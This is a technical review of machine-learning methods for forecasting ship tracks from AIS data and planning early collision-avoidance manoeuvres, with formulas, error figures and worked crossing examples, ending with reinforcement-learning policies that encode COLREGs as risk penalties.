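When the own ship meets a new target, the forecaster must decide which group the target belongs to. Murray and Perera describe a classifier that begins with another recurrent network, which turns the target's track so far into a list of numbers. The classifier appends the ship's length and a second list that represents its type, and passes everything through further layers, which give each group $k$ a score $s_k$. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

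$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

The training loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct group $c$. The loss is 0.1 when this probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. A ship's type and length help the classifier because two ships can approach a buoy on the same track and then go different ways. For example, a large tanker may be about to turn and pick up a pilot, while a local ferry carries straight on.

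A wrong match can make the forecast much less accurate. In their 2020 study, Murray and Perera tested forecasts for 100 randomly chosen ships near Tromsø and matched 67% of the ships correctly, though with a simpler classifier that compared each ship with its seven nearest neighbours. After 30 minutes, the median error was 1.6% of the distance sailed for correctly matched ships and 9.6% for the others. For a ship at 9 knots, like the westbound one in the crossing example, those errors are about 130 and 800 metres.

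Many of the wrong matches were probably mild, because the program had chosen the right route but the wrong side of the lane or the wrong speed. According to the study, using more groups allows more specific forecasts but makes it harder to choose the right group.

### Forecasting within the group

Each group has its own sequence-to-sequence model, a pair of recurrent networks in which the first reads the past track and the second writes out future positions one after another. Murray and Perera added attention, which lets the second network look back over the whole past track at every step and give more weight to some parts than to others. To forecast a turn, it might rely on the moment when the ship began to slow down. Designers usually train such models to minimise the mean squared distance between the forecast positions $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_h$ and the true positions $\mathbf{p}_h$ over the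 $H$ steps of the forecast:

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\|\hat{\mathbf{p}}_h-\mathbf{p}_h\|^2 .$$

The forecaster in Murray and Perera's framework study runs the models for the most likely groups, so the user can see more than one possible track. It does not average their forecasts because, according to the 2020 paper, a forecast interpolated between two groups could be a track that no ship would follow.

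The framework's mean error of about 500 metres after 30 minutes corresponds to misjudging the ship's average speed by about half a knot. This distance is also close to the average at which ships pass head-on off Norway, according to the AIS study by Hagen and colleagues, so the error matters a great deal when planning a manoeuvre.

Murray and Perera compared these forecasts with those of a single model trained on all the region's tracks. Grouping reduced the error in 30-minute forecasts by 64%, which implies that the single model was off by about 1.4 kilometres. Attention also improved on the plain sequence-to-sequence design that Forti and colleagues applied to AIS data in 2020. That design had outperformed an older statistical method, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

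This is good evidence that separating the routes helps this kind of recurrent network, but weaker evidence that grouping helps in general, because a more powerful single model might learn to tell the routes apart by itself.

### Transformers, diffusion models and interaction

Most newer forecasters take that second approach. Many are transformers, networks that relate all the points of a track to one another at once instead of reading them in order. It is hard to say how much better they are because, as *EnvShip* explains, researchers clean the data differently, forecast over different periods and test on different ships. A lower error may therefore come from the data rather than the model.

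Many forecasting methods can't be compared because their horizons differ too much. *STGDPM* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible track remains. It represents up to 131 ships in a scene as a network of linked points, but forecasts only 50 to 150 seconds ahead. That may help in a close encounter but is far too short for proactive collision avoidance.

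At the other extreme, Ferneding, Lietavcova and colleagues (2026) forecast one to five hours ahead in Danish waters with *TempTPI*. It uses an Informer, a kind of transformer designed to handle long sequences with less computation. At five hours, its mean squared error was 55% lower than that of an earlier transformer, which means its typical distance error was only about a third lower.

*Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* provides the closest comparison. It tested forecasts of one to three hours on 248 tanker tracks in the Gulf of St. Lawrence. One of its baselines is the recurrent model from *Deep Learning Methods for Vessel Trajectory Prediction based on Recurrent Neural Networks* by Capobianco, Millefiori and colleagues (2021). This model closely resembles the ones that Murray and Perera trained for each group.

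| Mean error in metres | Average over the first hour | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model of Capobianco and colleagues | 1,321 | 2,684 | 6,667 | 12,115 |
| Standard transformer | 1,365 | 2,420 | 5,725 | 9,735 |
| New transformer | 1,147 | 1,537 | 3,002 | 5,027 |

If the error grows steadily, its average over an hour equals the error at 30 minutes. The new transformer would then be wrong by about 1.1 kilometres at 30 minutes, more than twice as much as the 2021 framework. But the transformer had to cover a region some 1,200 kilometres wide without a separate model for each route, so its larger error doesn't mean that forecasting has got worse.

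An error that rose steadily from zero to 1,537 metres would average about 770 metres over the hour, but the model's error averages 1,147. This suggests that its forecasts are several hundred metres off almost from the start, when extending the ship's present course would be nearly perfect. This may be because the model outputs absolute latitudes and longitudes, scaled to the whole gulf, instead of movements from the last known position. The study compares the model only with five other neural networks, so readers can't tell whether extending the ship's course in a straight line would have been more accurate at 30 minutes.

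The model's nine inputs all describe a single ship, and the program runs the model separately for each neighbour. The forecast for one ship therefore can't depend on what another does, although the paper's title refers to interaction between ships. The study adds a useful measure, the joint error, which averages over all ships in a scene. In one example, the joint error at the end of two hours was 2,067 metres, although the forecast for the main ship was only 499 metres off.

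Forecasting models that use the tracks of neighbouring ships have produced mixed results. *Protocol before progress* (2026), a study of how researchers test AIS forecasters, found that these tracks gave no detectable benefit on Danish data in any type of encounter. Ma and colleagues found that the tracks help mainly where ships interact a lot, while maps of the surroundings help most where the coastline restricts movement.

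These results make sense for proactive avoidance, because long before a meeting the target's route matters more than the ships around it. The exception is a target that will soon have to give way to a third ship, since a route model could miss the target's turn completely.

### Averages, forks and worst cases

The forecasts that matter most can be much less accurate than the mean error suggests. A forecaster that is 200 metres off for nine ships and 3,200 metres off for the tenth has a mean error of 500 metres, the same as one that is always 500 metres off. A designer could allow for the constant error with a fixed safety margin, but not for the varying one.

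Some researchers therefore report the tail of the error distribution. The model in *Hierarchical Two-Stage Framework for Environment-Aware Long-Horizon Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reduced the average error by 25% compared with earlier methods, but the 95th percentile of its final error was 5.46 kilometres. One forecast in twenty was even further off, so the paper is too generous in describing this as capping the worst case. In busy waters, an autonomous ship might forecast twenty targets within an hour, so an error that large could occur about once an hour.

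*Reliability comparison of vessel trajectory prediction models via Probability of Detection* (2025) offers a measure closer to what a navigator needs. The user chooses the largest acceptable error, and the method estimates the probability of staying below it at each point in the forecast, with a lower confidence bound that allows for limited data. The study applied the method to ships going up the Rhine and reported separate results for ships that were meeting others, overtaking or being overtaken. Its forecasts reached only about five minutes ahead, but researchers could use the same measure for 30-minute forecasts.

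A fork in the route causes a different problem. Suppose the westbound ship, travelling at 9 knots, will reach the pilot buoy in 20 minutes, and half of such ships turn south there while the rest continue west. After 30 minutes, the ship will be 1.5 miles either south or west of the buoy. A single model that minimises squared error will predict a position halfway between these two points, 1.1 miles from each, where no ship on these routes sails.

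A model that always forecasts the turn would be exactly right half the time and 2.1 miles off the other half. Its mean error is also 1.1 miles, so the two models score the same on this common measure, and the model that is never right has the lower mean squared error. A useful forecast would give both possible tracks, each with a probability of 50%.

Murray and Perera's framework can give this answer if it shows both groups, not just the more likely one. TrAISformer, a transformer by Nguyen and Fablet, instead divides positions, speeds and courses into small intervals and estimates a probability for each. *NaviAIS* (2026) represents the shipping lanes explicitly, generates several candidate tracks and evaluates them by their consequences.

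The accuracy of a forecast with several tracks is easy to overstate. Some studies have a model generate 16 possible tracks and count only the one closest to the ship's actual track. An officer can't know in advance which track that will be, so *Protocol before progress* compares the best-of-16 error with the error of the single track that the model builds from its most probable choice at each step.

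It also distinguishes two ways of running a model. In a real forecast, the model builds each step on its own previous output, so errors accumulate. In a teacher-forced test, the researcher supplies the true position before each step, so the model only ever predicts one step ahead. The accuracy of a 30-minute forecast can therefore be measured only in the first way.

### Knowing how uncertain a forecast is

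A forecaster should also state how far off it might be. The 2020 study drew ellipses around each forecast position at one, two and three standard deviations ($\sigma$). For a two-dimensional normal distribution, the share of true positions that should fall inside the ellipse at $k$ standard deviations is

$$1-e^{-k^2/2},$$

or 39%, 86% and 99%. Murray and Perera counted how many ships actually ended up inside after 30 minutes:

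| Ellipse | Expected | All ships | Passenger ships | Other ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1$\sigma$ | 39% | 37% | 11% | 41% |
| 2$\sigma$ | 86% | 63% | 22% | 70% |
| 3$\sigma$ | 99% | 75% | 33% | 82% |

The smallest ellipse contained about the right share of ships, but the largest, at 3$\sigma$, missed one in four when it should have missed one in a hundred. A planner that assumed ships always stay inside the 3$\sigma$ ellipse would often be wrong. These figures include only correctly matched ships, and for the other third, the ellipse may lie around the wrong route.

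Some of the misses were harmless. One ferry's past tracks all ended at the same berth, so the ellipse was tiny, and the ferry fell outside it even though the forecast was less than 20 metres off. Murray and Perera suspect that similar cases also affected the results for other ship types. They warn against simply enlarging the ellipses, because a navigator would then see a risk of collision over a very large area and might act unnecessarily.

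*Probabilistic Ship Trajectory Forecasting using Transformer Models on AIS Data* predicts an interval directly. This 2026 study found that the true track lay inside the interval in about 91% of cases in the Øresund, the strait between Denmark and Sweden. Judging that result requires knowing what share of tracks the interval was meant to contain, since 91% is very close to a target of 90% but well short of 99%. The interval's width matters too, because a model could reach 100% by including the whole strait.

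Forecasts can have good overall coverage and still be poor where a route forks. An ellipse around the midpoint between two branches could contain both and look well calibrated, while giving its highest probability to the empty water between them. Designers should therefore check coverage separately for ships near junctions and for each ship type.

### New ships, waters and seasons

Researchers cut long AIS tracks into overlapping pieces. If one piece is in the training data and an overlapping piece is in the test data, the model can score well by memorising, which makes the test unfair. Ma and colleagues prevent this by assigning all of each ship's tracks to either the training, validation or test set.

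This test may be too strict for a system that will work in one region. The own ship will meet the same ferries week after week, so recognising them is legitimate. Training on one year of data and testing on the next would be closer to real use, and would also show whether a new ferry timetable or a moved buoy makes the forecasts less accurate.

A harder test is to forecast ships in waters missing from the training data. *Protocol before progress* includes such a test by splitting its data by longitude, and *EnvShip* leaves out one of its four regions at a time. In *EnvShip*, training on several regions improved forecasts in most settings, but some combinations made them worse, apparently because ships in the regions behave too differently. The amount of data also varies widely by region. For forecasts of up to an hour, *EnvShip* has 58,158 samples from Denmark but only 2,779 from Norway and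 1,154 from Greece.

Murray and Perera's framework can't pass a test of this kind because its groups are the routes of one region. An ocean-going ship would need a separate set of models, trained on local records, for every coast it visits. A human navigator new to a port also lacks local experience, but can read the chart and sailing directions or take a pilot on board.

Seasons receive less attention. The Danish and American records in *EnvShip* each cover a single month, and the Norwegian ones cover August and September, so a model could do well on them without being trained on winter traffic. *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (Bhattacharya, Pichardo Vicencio and colleagues, 2026) is a better source for studying seasonal changes, with 229 million points from April 2021 to December 2022, and it includes lakes and waters that freeze. Ice closes some routes and creates others,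 so a model trained only on the summer months should fail there in winter. But the data contain just one complete winter, so researchers can't train a model on one full winter and test it on another.

### Ships without AIS and unusual behaviour

AIS is compulsory for international commercial ships above a certain tonnage. Small craft without it are harder to forecast, because they send no AIS signal and the training data contain no similar boats. The own ship's radar can track such a boat, but it doesn't provide a type or length for the classifier. Radar also doesn't fill the gap in the training data, so a model trained on merchant ships might predict that a yacht will follow the deep-water channel.

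Researchers have begun to combine AIS with other data. *Multimodal Neural Networks and Data Preprocessing for Ship Trajectory Prediction* (Sokolovas, 2023) adds radar, electronic charts and weather data, and *CmIVTP* (2026) adds the movement of ships across camera images. Both could help with ships that don't transmit, but small boats are hard to make out on camera at the distances where proactive avoidance takes place. For such boats, the own ship will probably have to rely on conventional collision avoidance at shorter range. Falsified or jammed AIS signals are a separate hazard.

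Ships that do transmit can still behave unusually. *Ship behavior prediction via trajectory extraction-based clustering for maritime situation awareness* (Murray and Perera, 2021) reports that vessels with abnormal behaviour made the results worse in some situations. The pipeline's design makes this likely. HDBSCAN labels rare tracks as noise, so no model learns from them unless the designer finds another use for them. The softmax probabilities always sum to one, so the classifier will still assign a drifting ship to some route, perhaps with high confidence, unless the designer adds a category for unknown behaviour.

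Data cleaning removes further cases. Ma and colleagues exclude stretches in which a ship is mostly stationary, and the Gulf of St. Lawrence study drops every point below half a knot. Both choices are sensible for forecasting ordinary voyages, but they leave the models with few examples of a ship that has lost engine power and is slowly coming to a stop, which an officer would want to know about. Tu and colleagues note that ships with irregular motion are less predictable and pose a higher risk of collision, especially in dense traffic.

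Checking earlier forecasts against what the target actually did is a partial remedy. In a thesis on maritime surveillance, Olesen describes how sequence-to-sequence models and variational autoencoders can detect abnormal tracks, because the error in predicting or reconstructing them is large. An autonomous ship could compare its forecast from ten minutes ago with the target's current position. If the two differ by much more than usual, it could stop using the route model for that target, assume the target will hold its present course and speed, with a wide margin, and alert a person. This check only works after the target has started to behave oddly, so it can't predict a sudden turn.

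### How far the comparison with mental models holds

The classifier corresponds to pattern matching in the mental-model theory from the previous section, and each group's forecasting model to the transition function. Training is like refining a mental model, because it repeatedly compares forecasts with real tracks and adjusts the network. Unlike a navigator, who keeps learning during every watch, the trained network changes only when someone retrains it.

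Murray and Perera chose their machine learning techniques to match the theory of human situation awareness. Their conclusion that machine learning mirrors the mechanisms behind that awareness therefore reflects their design and isn't a finding about navigators. Their results can't confirm the theory either. Forecasts improved as the number of groups increased, which fits the theory that experienced navigators do better because they have more categories. But the improvement can also be explained statistically, because tracks within a narrow group vary less and are easier to predict whether or not people think in categories.

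The program's categories also contain much less information than a navigator's. The program groups the ships that turn at the pilot buoy by the similar curves of their tracks, while the navigator knows that they turn because they need a pilot. Both may forecast the turn equally well as long as nothing changes. But if the port authority moves the pilot station three miles north and announces the move, a navigator who has read the notice will expect the ships to turn somewhere else that same day. The program will continue to forecast the old turn until enough ships have made the new one and someone has retrained the models.

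Researchers could study such a change by taking AIS records from the weeks before and after it, giving experienced navigators the notice, and comparing their forecasts with the program's for the same ships. If the program did as well as the navigators only before the change, it would have learned the traffic patterns but not the reasons for them. A program that could also read the notice might do better, but the 2021 framework has no input for notices.

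Comparing which ships a navigator and a program get wrong would also help. Both could have a mean error of 500 metres, yet the navigator might fail on fast ferries and the program on fishing boats. That would suggest that they work differently, and a person in a remote operations centre could catch mistakes that the program tends to make. If both failed on the same ships, the case for similar mechanisms would be stronger, but the person would be a poorer safeguard.

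An autonomous ship can avoid other ships without thinking like a navigator. A forecaster with a different design would work just as well if its errors were small enough and its uncertainty estimates were accurate. Comparing the system to a navigator does harm only if it leads people to trust the system in untested situations because they assume it will handle them as an experienced officer would.

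## Planning a manoeuvre from a forecast

Once the own ship has a forecast of another ship's position, it must still choose how to respond. The review *Ship collision avoidance methods* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) divides collision avoidance into predicting motion, detecting conflicts and resolving them. Many of the studies it covers predict motion by assuming constant velocity. A planner that acts half an hour ahead needs better forecasts than that, and must also handle predicted tracks that bend, fork and may be wrong.

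Many planners use model predictive control (MPC). The program predicts the outcome of each possible manoeuvre over a fixed period, starts the best one, and repeats the calculation a few seconds later with new measurements.

### Scenario-based control

Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (2016), proposed a simple planner that several later ones extend. It chooses from 52 manoeuvres, each combining one of 13 course offsets, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, with one of four engine commands: normal speed, slow, stop or full reverse. One of the 52 is to carry on as planned.

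The program simulates the own ship under each manoeuvre, including the slow response of rudder and engine and the effects of wind and current. It extends the target ships' tracks in straight lines. For manoeuvre $k$ and target $i$, it then calculates a risk factor at each future time $t$:

$$R_i^k(t)=\frac{1}{|t-t_0|^{p}}\left(\frac{d_{\text{safe}}}{d_i^k(t)}\right)^{q}\quad\text{if } d_i^k(t)\le d_{\text{safe}},\ \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

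Here $t_0$ is the present, $d_i^k(t)$ is the predicted distance between the ships, and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance the designer wants to keep. With the typical exponents $p=1$ and $q=4$, halving the distance makes the risk 16 times as large, and doubling the time until the event halves the risk.

The total hazard of a manoeuvre is

$$H^k=\max_{i,t}\big(C_i^k(t)\,R_i^k(t)+\kappa_i\,\mu_i^k(t)\big)+f^k+g^k .$$

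The collision cost $C$ grows with the square of the ships' relative speed. The indicator $\mu$ is 1 if the manoeuvre would break the head-on or crossing rule, and $\kappa$ sets the penalty for doing so. The term $f$ penalises leaving the planned course and speed, with a larger penalty for turns to port, and also penalises switching from the previous choice. The last term, $g$, penalises grounding. The program picks the manoeuvre with the lowest $H^k$ and repeats the calculation every five seconds.

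The program checks every manoeuvre on the list, so it always finds the best one on it, and the designer knows in advance how many simulations that takes. Allowing one more change of manoeuvre later in the period raises the number of simulations from 52 to 2,704.

To allow for errors in the straight-line forecasts, Johansen and colleagues added cases in which each target moves 1 metre per second faster or slower, or 3 degrees to either side. With these cases included, the own ship in a simulated crossing with several ships stopped and let the others pass instead of steering between them. But over half an hour, a speed error of 1 metre per second shifts a ship's forecast position by 1.8 kilometres. A planner that allowed for this much error at long range would predict conflicts almost everywhere, which is a good reason to give it learned forecasts.

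The original settings would also need changing for proactive avoidance. With $p=1$, a close pass 30 minutes ahead counts a third as much as the same pass 10 minutes ahead, so the program tends to delay manoeuvres. Johansen and colleagues chose this weighting because short forecasts are usually more accurate and leave less time to respond. The 15-degree steps are too coarse for the small alterations that Murray and Perera have in mind.

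### Replacing the straight lines

Later planners kept the list of manoeuvres but changed the forecasts. *Collaborative Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Ships Using Informed Scenario-Based Model Predictive Control* (2022) uses route plans that ships exchange. *A collision avoidance algorithm with intention prediction for inland waterways ships* (2023) adds predicted course changes by nearby ships. A forecasting model trained on past traffic could likewise supply the planner with several possible tracks for each target.

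If track $j$ has probability $w_j$, the chance of losing the safe distance under manoeuvre $k$ is

$$P^k=\sum_j w_j\,\Pr\big(\min_t d^k(t)<d_{\text{safe}}\;\big|\;\text{track } j\big).$$

The probability on the right depends on how far the ship may stray from each forecast track. *On Collision Risk Assessment for Autonomous Ships Using Scenario-Based MPC* (Tengesdal, Brekke and Johansen, 2020) estimates it by sampling. Its planner draws 100 possible positions and velocities for a target and counts how many lead into a safety zone around the own ship. A filter then smooths the estimate from one calculation to the next.

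In a simulated head-on meeting with a very uncertain radar track, this planner kept a larger margin than the original version of the method, which slightly entered the safety zone. But the new planner planned only 200 seconds ahead, used a safety radius of 40 metres, and still assumed straight tracks. It also kept the uncertainty constant throughout the prediction. That may be tolerable over 200 seconds, but a planner that predicts 30 minutes ahead must let the uncertainty grow.

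The planner can add $P^k$ to its cost function or set a limit on it that no manoeuvre may exceed. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) does both. Its planner grows a tree of possible paths, adds up distance, heading changes and risk along each branch, and rejects any branch that exceeds the risk limit. Tengesdal and colleagues preferred to use only a cost, because a strict limit can leave the ship with no permitted manoeuvre. This is less of a problem for a planner that acts early, because if no small change satisfies the limit, there is still time for a large one.

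### A crossing at 15 knots

Suppose the own ship is heading north at 15 knots and a target to starboard is heading west at 15 knots, and both will reach the same point in 30 minutes. They are 10.6 nautical miles apart. If the own ship slows to speed $u$ at a time $T$ before the collision, in hours, the formula for DCPA gives

$$\mathrm{DCPA}=\frac{15\,T\,(15-u)}{\sqrt{15^2+u^2}} .$$

Setting this to one mile gives the second column of the table. The third column shows the turn to starboard that would have the same effect at full speed.

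| Time before collision | Speed reduction for a one-mile pass | Or turn to starboard | Speed reduction for a 95% chance of at least one mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 2.6 knots | 11° | 3.4 knots |
| 20 min | 3.8 knots | 16° | 4.5 knots |
| 10 min | 6.8 knots | 33° | 7.5 knots |

Acting early makes the manoeuvre gentler but doesn't save much time. To pass a mile behind the target, the own ship must fall about 1.4 miles behind schedule, which delays it by five to six minutes whether it starts 30 or 10 minutes ahead. The calculation assumes that the ship changes speed instantly, but a heavy ship may be unable to lose 6.8 knots quickly enough.

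The last column allows for the 500-metre average error of Murray and Perera's 30-minute forecasts. If errors follow a normal distribution and are equally likely in every direction, this average corresponds to a standard deviation of about 400 metres in the passing distance. A planner that aims for one mile will then fall short half the time, but will pass within half a mile in only about 1% of cases. Aiming for 1.35 miles raises the chance of a full mile to 95%. The figures for 20 and 10 minutes assume that the error grows steadily with time. Real errors have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so these margins are probably too small.

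Early action clearly helps in this example. Even with a forecast error of 500 metres, the ships would pass within 0.3 miles of each other if neither manoeuvred.

A manoeuvre is more likely to be unnecessary when the predicted passing distance is close to the planner's limit. If the planner predicts a pass of 0.9 miles, there is about a one-in-three chance that the ships would have passed more than a mile apart anyway. Many officers off Norway accept half a mile, so a planner with a one-mile limit will make many manoeuvres that they would consider unnecessary.

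Slowing down can also create a new conflict. Suppose a third ship is following the target 1.6 miles behind, on the same course and at the same speed. At 15 knots, the own ship would cross 1.1 miles clear of the third ship. If the own ship slows by 2.6 knots to avoid the target, it will pass within 50 metres of the third ship about 36 minutes later. A planner with a 30-minute forecast would not detect this conflict when choosing the speed. It needs a longer forecast, or at least a rule for checking what happens just after the forecast ends. The own ship would have to slow by 4.6 knots to pass a mile behind both ships.

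### Using the intentions of other ships

In *Design and Validation of an Intention-Aware Probabilistic Framework for Trajectory Prediction*, Mahipala, Tengesdal and colleagues (2025) use a dynamic Bayesian network to try to infer what the officer on another ship intends to do. The network is a set of linked variables whose probabilities change as new measurements arrive. The unknown variables include how much time before the closest point of approach the officer considers ample, what distance they consider safe, whether they intend to follow the COLREGs, and what kind of encounter they think they are in. The model therefore allows for two officers who read the same situation differently.

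As the target moves, the network gives more weight to the intentions that fit the target's behaviour. The program then generates possible future tracks and estimates how well each fits those intentions, the nearby land and the target's next waypoint. In tests on recorded encounters, it scored six tracks at a time and converted the scores to percentages. A planner like Johansen and colleagues' could use these percentages as the weights $w_j$.

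In one recorded head-on meeting, a ship turned to port towards its next waypoint when it should have turned to starboard. After three minutes, the network correctly favoured the tracks that led to the waypoint. However, the researchers had worked out the waypoint from the AIS data for the encounter. An autonomous ship would need to get it from route exchange or a separate forecast.

The starting probabilities come from 1,377 encounters off Norway. For "ample time", Mahipala and colleagues measured the time from the start of each record to the closest point, which may not reflect when the officer thought action was necessary. The method also assumes that risk of collision already exists, so it suits the encounter itself better than the period before it.

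In *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance*, Jeong, Chadda and Quattrini Li (2024) predict only whether a target will pass on the left or the right. They argue that track forecasts with errors of hundreds of metres may be good enough for the open ocean but not for crowded waters. A recurrent network trained on 37,345 ships from AIS and synthetic data estimates the probability that the target will pass on each side.

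Their planner favours manoeuvres that make the passing side less uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy

$$H=-\sum_{s\in\{\text{left},\,\text{right}\}}p_s\log_2 p_s .$$

If both sides are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If a turn by the own ship would change the probabilities to 95% and 5%, the entropy would fall to 0.29 bits. The planner weighs this reduction of 0.71 bits alongside safety and progress towards the destination.

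The gain is real, but it comes mostly from the turn changing the geometry so that passing on one side becomes much more likely. The own ship learns little about what the other officer intended. Jeong and colleagues also let a stand-on ship turn in this way and call it good seamanship. Once risk of collision exists, that is hard to reconcile with the Rule 17 duty to hold course and speed, unless the give-way ship is clearly failing to act.

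### Acting now or waiting

A planner that recalculates every five seconds does so 360 times in half an hour. If it changed the ship's course whenever the forecast shifted slightly, it would produce the series of small alterations that Rule 8 discourages. The penalty that Johansen and colleagues put on switching manoeuvres helps, but the planner also needs a way to predict when waiting will be beneficial.

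In the 15-knot crossing, the ships will be 8 miles apart about 23 minutes before the collision. A cautious planner would make no small changes after that, so it can wait about seven minutes. In that time, the required speed reduction rises from 2.6 to 3.4 knots, while the forecast error shrinks by only about a quarter. Waiting just for a slightly more accurate forecast is therefore rarely worthwhile.

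Waiting makes more sense if the target's route will soon become clear. Suppose half of all similar ships turn south at a buoy that the target will reach in five minutes. If the target turns, the conflict disappears. If it carries straight on, the own ship can still avoid it by slowing 3.1 knots, only half a knot more than before. The planner should wait. If the own ship slowed immediately, it would lose less than a minute before it could speed up again, but half the time both speed changes would be unnecessary.

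If the buoy is instead 15 minutes away, the ships will be only 5.3 miles apart by then, and the encounter rules may already apply. The planner should act now if a small change is safe on both possible tracks. If the change would cause a conflict on one of them, the own ship should hold its course and prepare for a normal give-way manoeuvre.

This also explains why Jeong and colleagues favour action where an early planner might wait. At close range, a clear turn by the own ship can settle which side the ships will pass on. Half an hour ahead, the main uncertainty is often the target's route, which a small turn by the own ship won't reveal.

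### Handing over to the encounter rules

An autonomous ship will still need a planner for COLREGs manoeuvres. Murray and Perera hope that preventing encounters will make such planners unnecessary, but some forecasts will be wrong and some boats will appear only at short range.

*Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues, 2019) combines three layers of planning on an autonomous surface vehicle (ASV). The top layer plans an energy-saving route around fixed obstacles. The middle layer follows this route while avoiding other ships according to the COLREGs, and holds course in a crossing when its own ship must stand on. The bottom layer plans less far ahead and uses different safety margins, so it takes over when another ship ignores its duties and comes too close. The system decides which rule applies from the geometry of the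 encounter and the distance and time to the closest point of approach.

A planner for proactive avoidance would fit between the top and middle layers. It should hand over as soon as the target comes within the chosen range, its DCPA and TCPA fall below the thresholds, or the forecast no longer leaves room for a small change. Relying on DCPA and TCPA alone, as the planner in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* does, could delay the handover if the target is about to turn towards the own ship.

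The early planner must also pass its new route to the middle layer. For example, the own ship may have slowed from 15 knots to 12.4 before becoming the stand-on ship in another encounter. If the middle layer still has the original schedule, it may speed up when the other ship's officer expects it to hold its speed. The middle layer should treat 12.4 knots as the speed to keep.

An early manoeuvre should be one that the encounter rules would also allow. In a head-on simulation by Johansen and colleagues, the own ship turned to port because the ships were too far apart for the program to apply the COLREGs and the port route was shorter. If such a turn fails to prevent an encounter, Rule 14 will require a turn to starboard, back across the other ship's bow. Slowing down or turning to starboard in the 15-knot crossing avoids this problem, because both take the own ship behind the target, which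 is preferred under Rule 15.

The early planner also needs to aim for a wider pass than the distance at which the middle layer reacts. If the planner aims for one mile and the middle layer reacts to anything less, a small forecast error will trigger a second manoeuvre. Slowing by another half a knot might then be enough to restore the distance, but Rule 8 requires a change large enough for the other officer to notice. Aiming for 1.35 miles at the start would usually avoid the second manoeuvre.

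Designers use the word "proactive" in different ways. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating situation-aware knowledge maps and dynamic window approach for safe path planning*, define proactive, defensive and collision distances around the ship. At their proactive distance, the ship already takes the actions that the COLREGs recommend. A system that combined their planner with Murray and Perera's approach would have to finish making small early changes before a target reached that distance.

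## Training a policy to choose the manoeuvre

A planner searches for a manoeuvre every few seconds while the ship is at sea. With a learned policy, most of the computation happens beforehand, as a neural network trains on thousands of short voyages in a simulator. On board, the network can then choose a command in about a millisecond. But the designer must express good seamanship as a score, and the policy will learn to act half an hour ahead only if doing so improves its score in the training voyages.

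### From observation to command

At each time step the policy, a neural network, receives an observation, which is a list of numbers such as the own ship's speed, its distance from the planned route, and the range and bearing of nearby ships. The network turns this list into an action, usually a rudder angle or turning force and a change of thrust. The simulator then advances every ship by one time step and returns a new observation and a reward. Designers typically give a small positive reward for getting closer to the destination and a large negative one for a collision.

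This kind of training is called reinforcement learning. Its aim is to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards:

$$G_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,r_{t+k}.$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps from now. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less.

In the 15-knot crossing from the previous section, an untrained policy would steer almost at random. In a few runs the own ship would happen to slow down, pass behind the target and arrive. Training makes the actions in those runs more likely, but it first has to work out which of several hundred actions deserve the credit. A second network helps by estimating the return $V(s)$ to expect from a situation $s$. The training program then calculates

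$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The first quantity measures how much better one step turned out than expected. The second, called the advantage, adds up these differences over the following steps, giving less weight to later ones through $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1. If the advantage is positive, the program makes the action more likely in similar situations.

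The studies below that train a policy in this way all use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at once. If $\rho_t$ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, the training objective stops increasing once a good action has become 20% more likely, so a few lucky voyages can't undo everything the policy has learned.

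### The COLREGs as a risk penalty

Many early policies learned only to avoid collisions. *A Survey of Recent Machine Learning Solutions for Ship Collision Avoidance* (Sarhadi, Naeem and Athanasopoulos, 2022) describes at least four from 2018 to 2020 that did not account for the COLREGs, including one meant for encounters between several ships.

Heiberg, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, put some of the rules into the reward. They considered the wording too ambiguous to program directly, so they used a measure of collision risk instead. They trained the policy on a simulated 1:70 scale model of a supply vessel in calm water. The policy observed 33 numbers. Six described the ship's motion and its position relative to the planned path, and the rest came from simulated distance sensors with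 a range of 1,500 metres, grouped into nine sectors. For each sector, the policy received the velocity of the nearest moving obstacle and a measure of how far the ship could travel in that direction. It controlled the forward thrust and the turning force.

For every ship in range, the reward included a penalty proportional to

$$\mathrm{CRI}=\max\big(0,\ 0.3\sqrt{u_D u_T}+0.2\,u_\theta+0.3\,u_R+0.2\,u_V\big).$$

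The terms $u_D$, $u_T$ and $u_R$ rise towards 1 as the DCPA, TCPA and current distance become dangerously small. The other two terms encode the traffic rules. The bearing term $u_\theta$ is 0.79 for a ship 60 degrees to starboard and 0.20 for a ship 60 degrees to port. The policy can learn Rule 14 from this term because, in a head-on meeting, a turn to starboard moves the other ship to the port side and reduces the penalty. The term $u_V$ is high when the target moves towards the own ship and negative when it moves away, which discourages crossing ahead of the target.

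Heiberg and colleagues began with weights suggested in the literature, then shifted weight from DCPA and TCPA to the other terms until the ship behaved as they wanted. The resulting incentives tend to produce lawful turns, but they do not specify who must give way.

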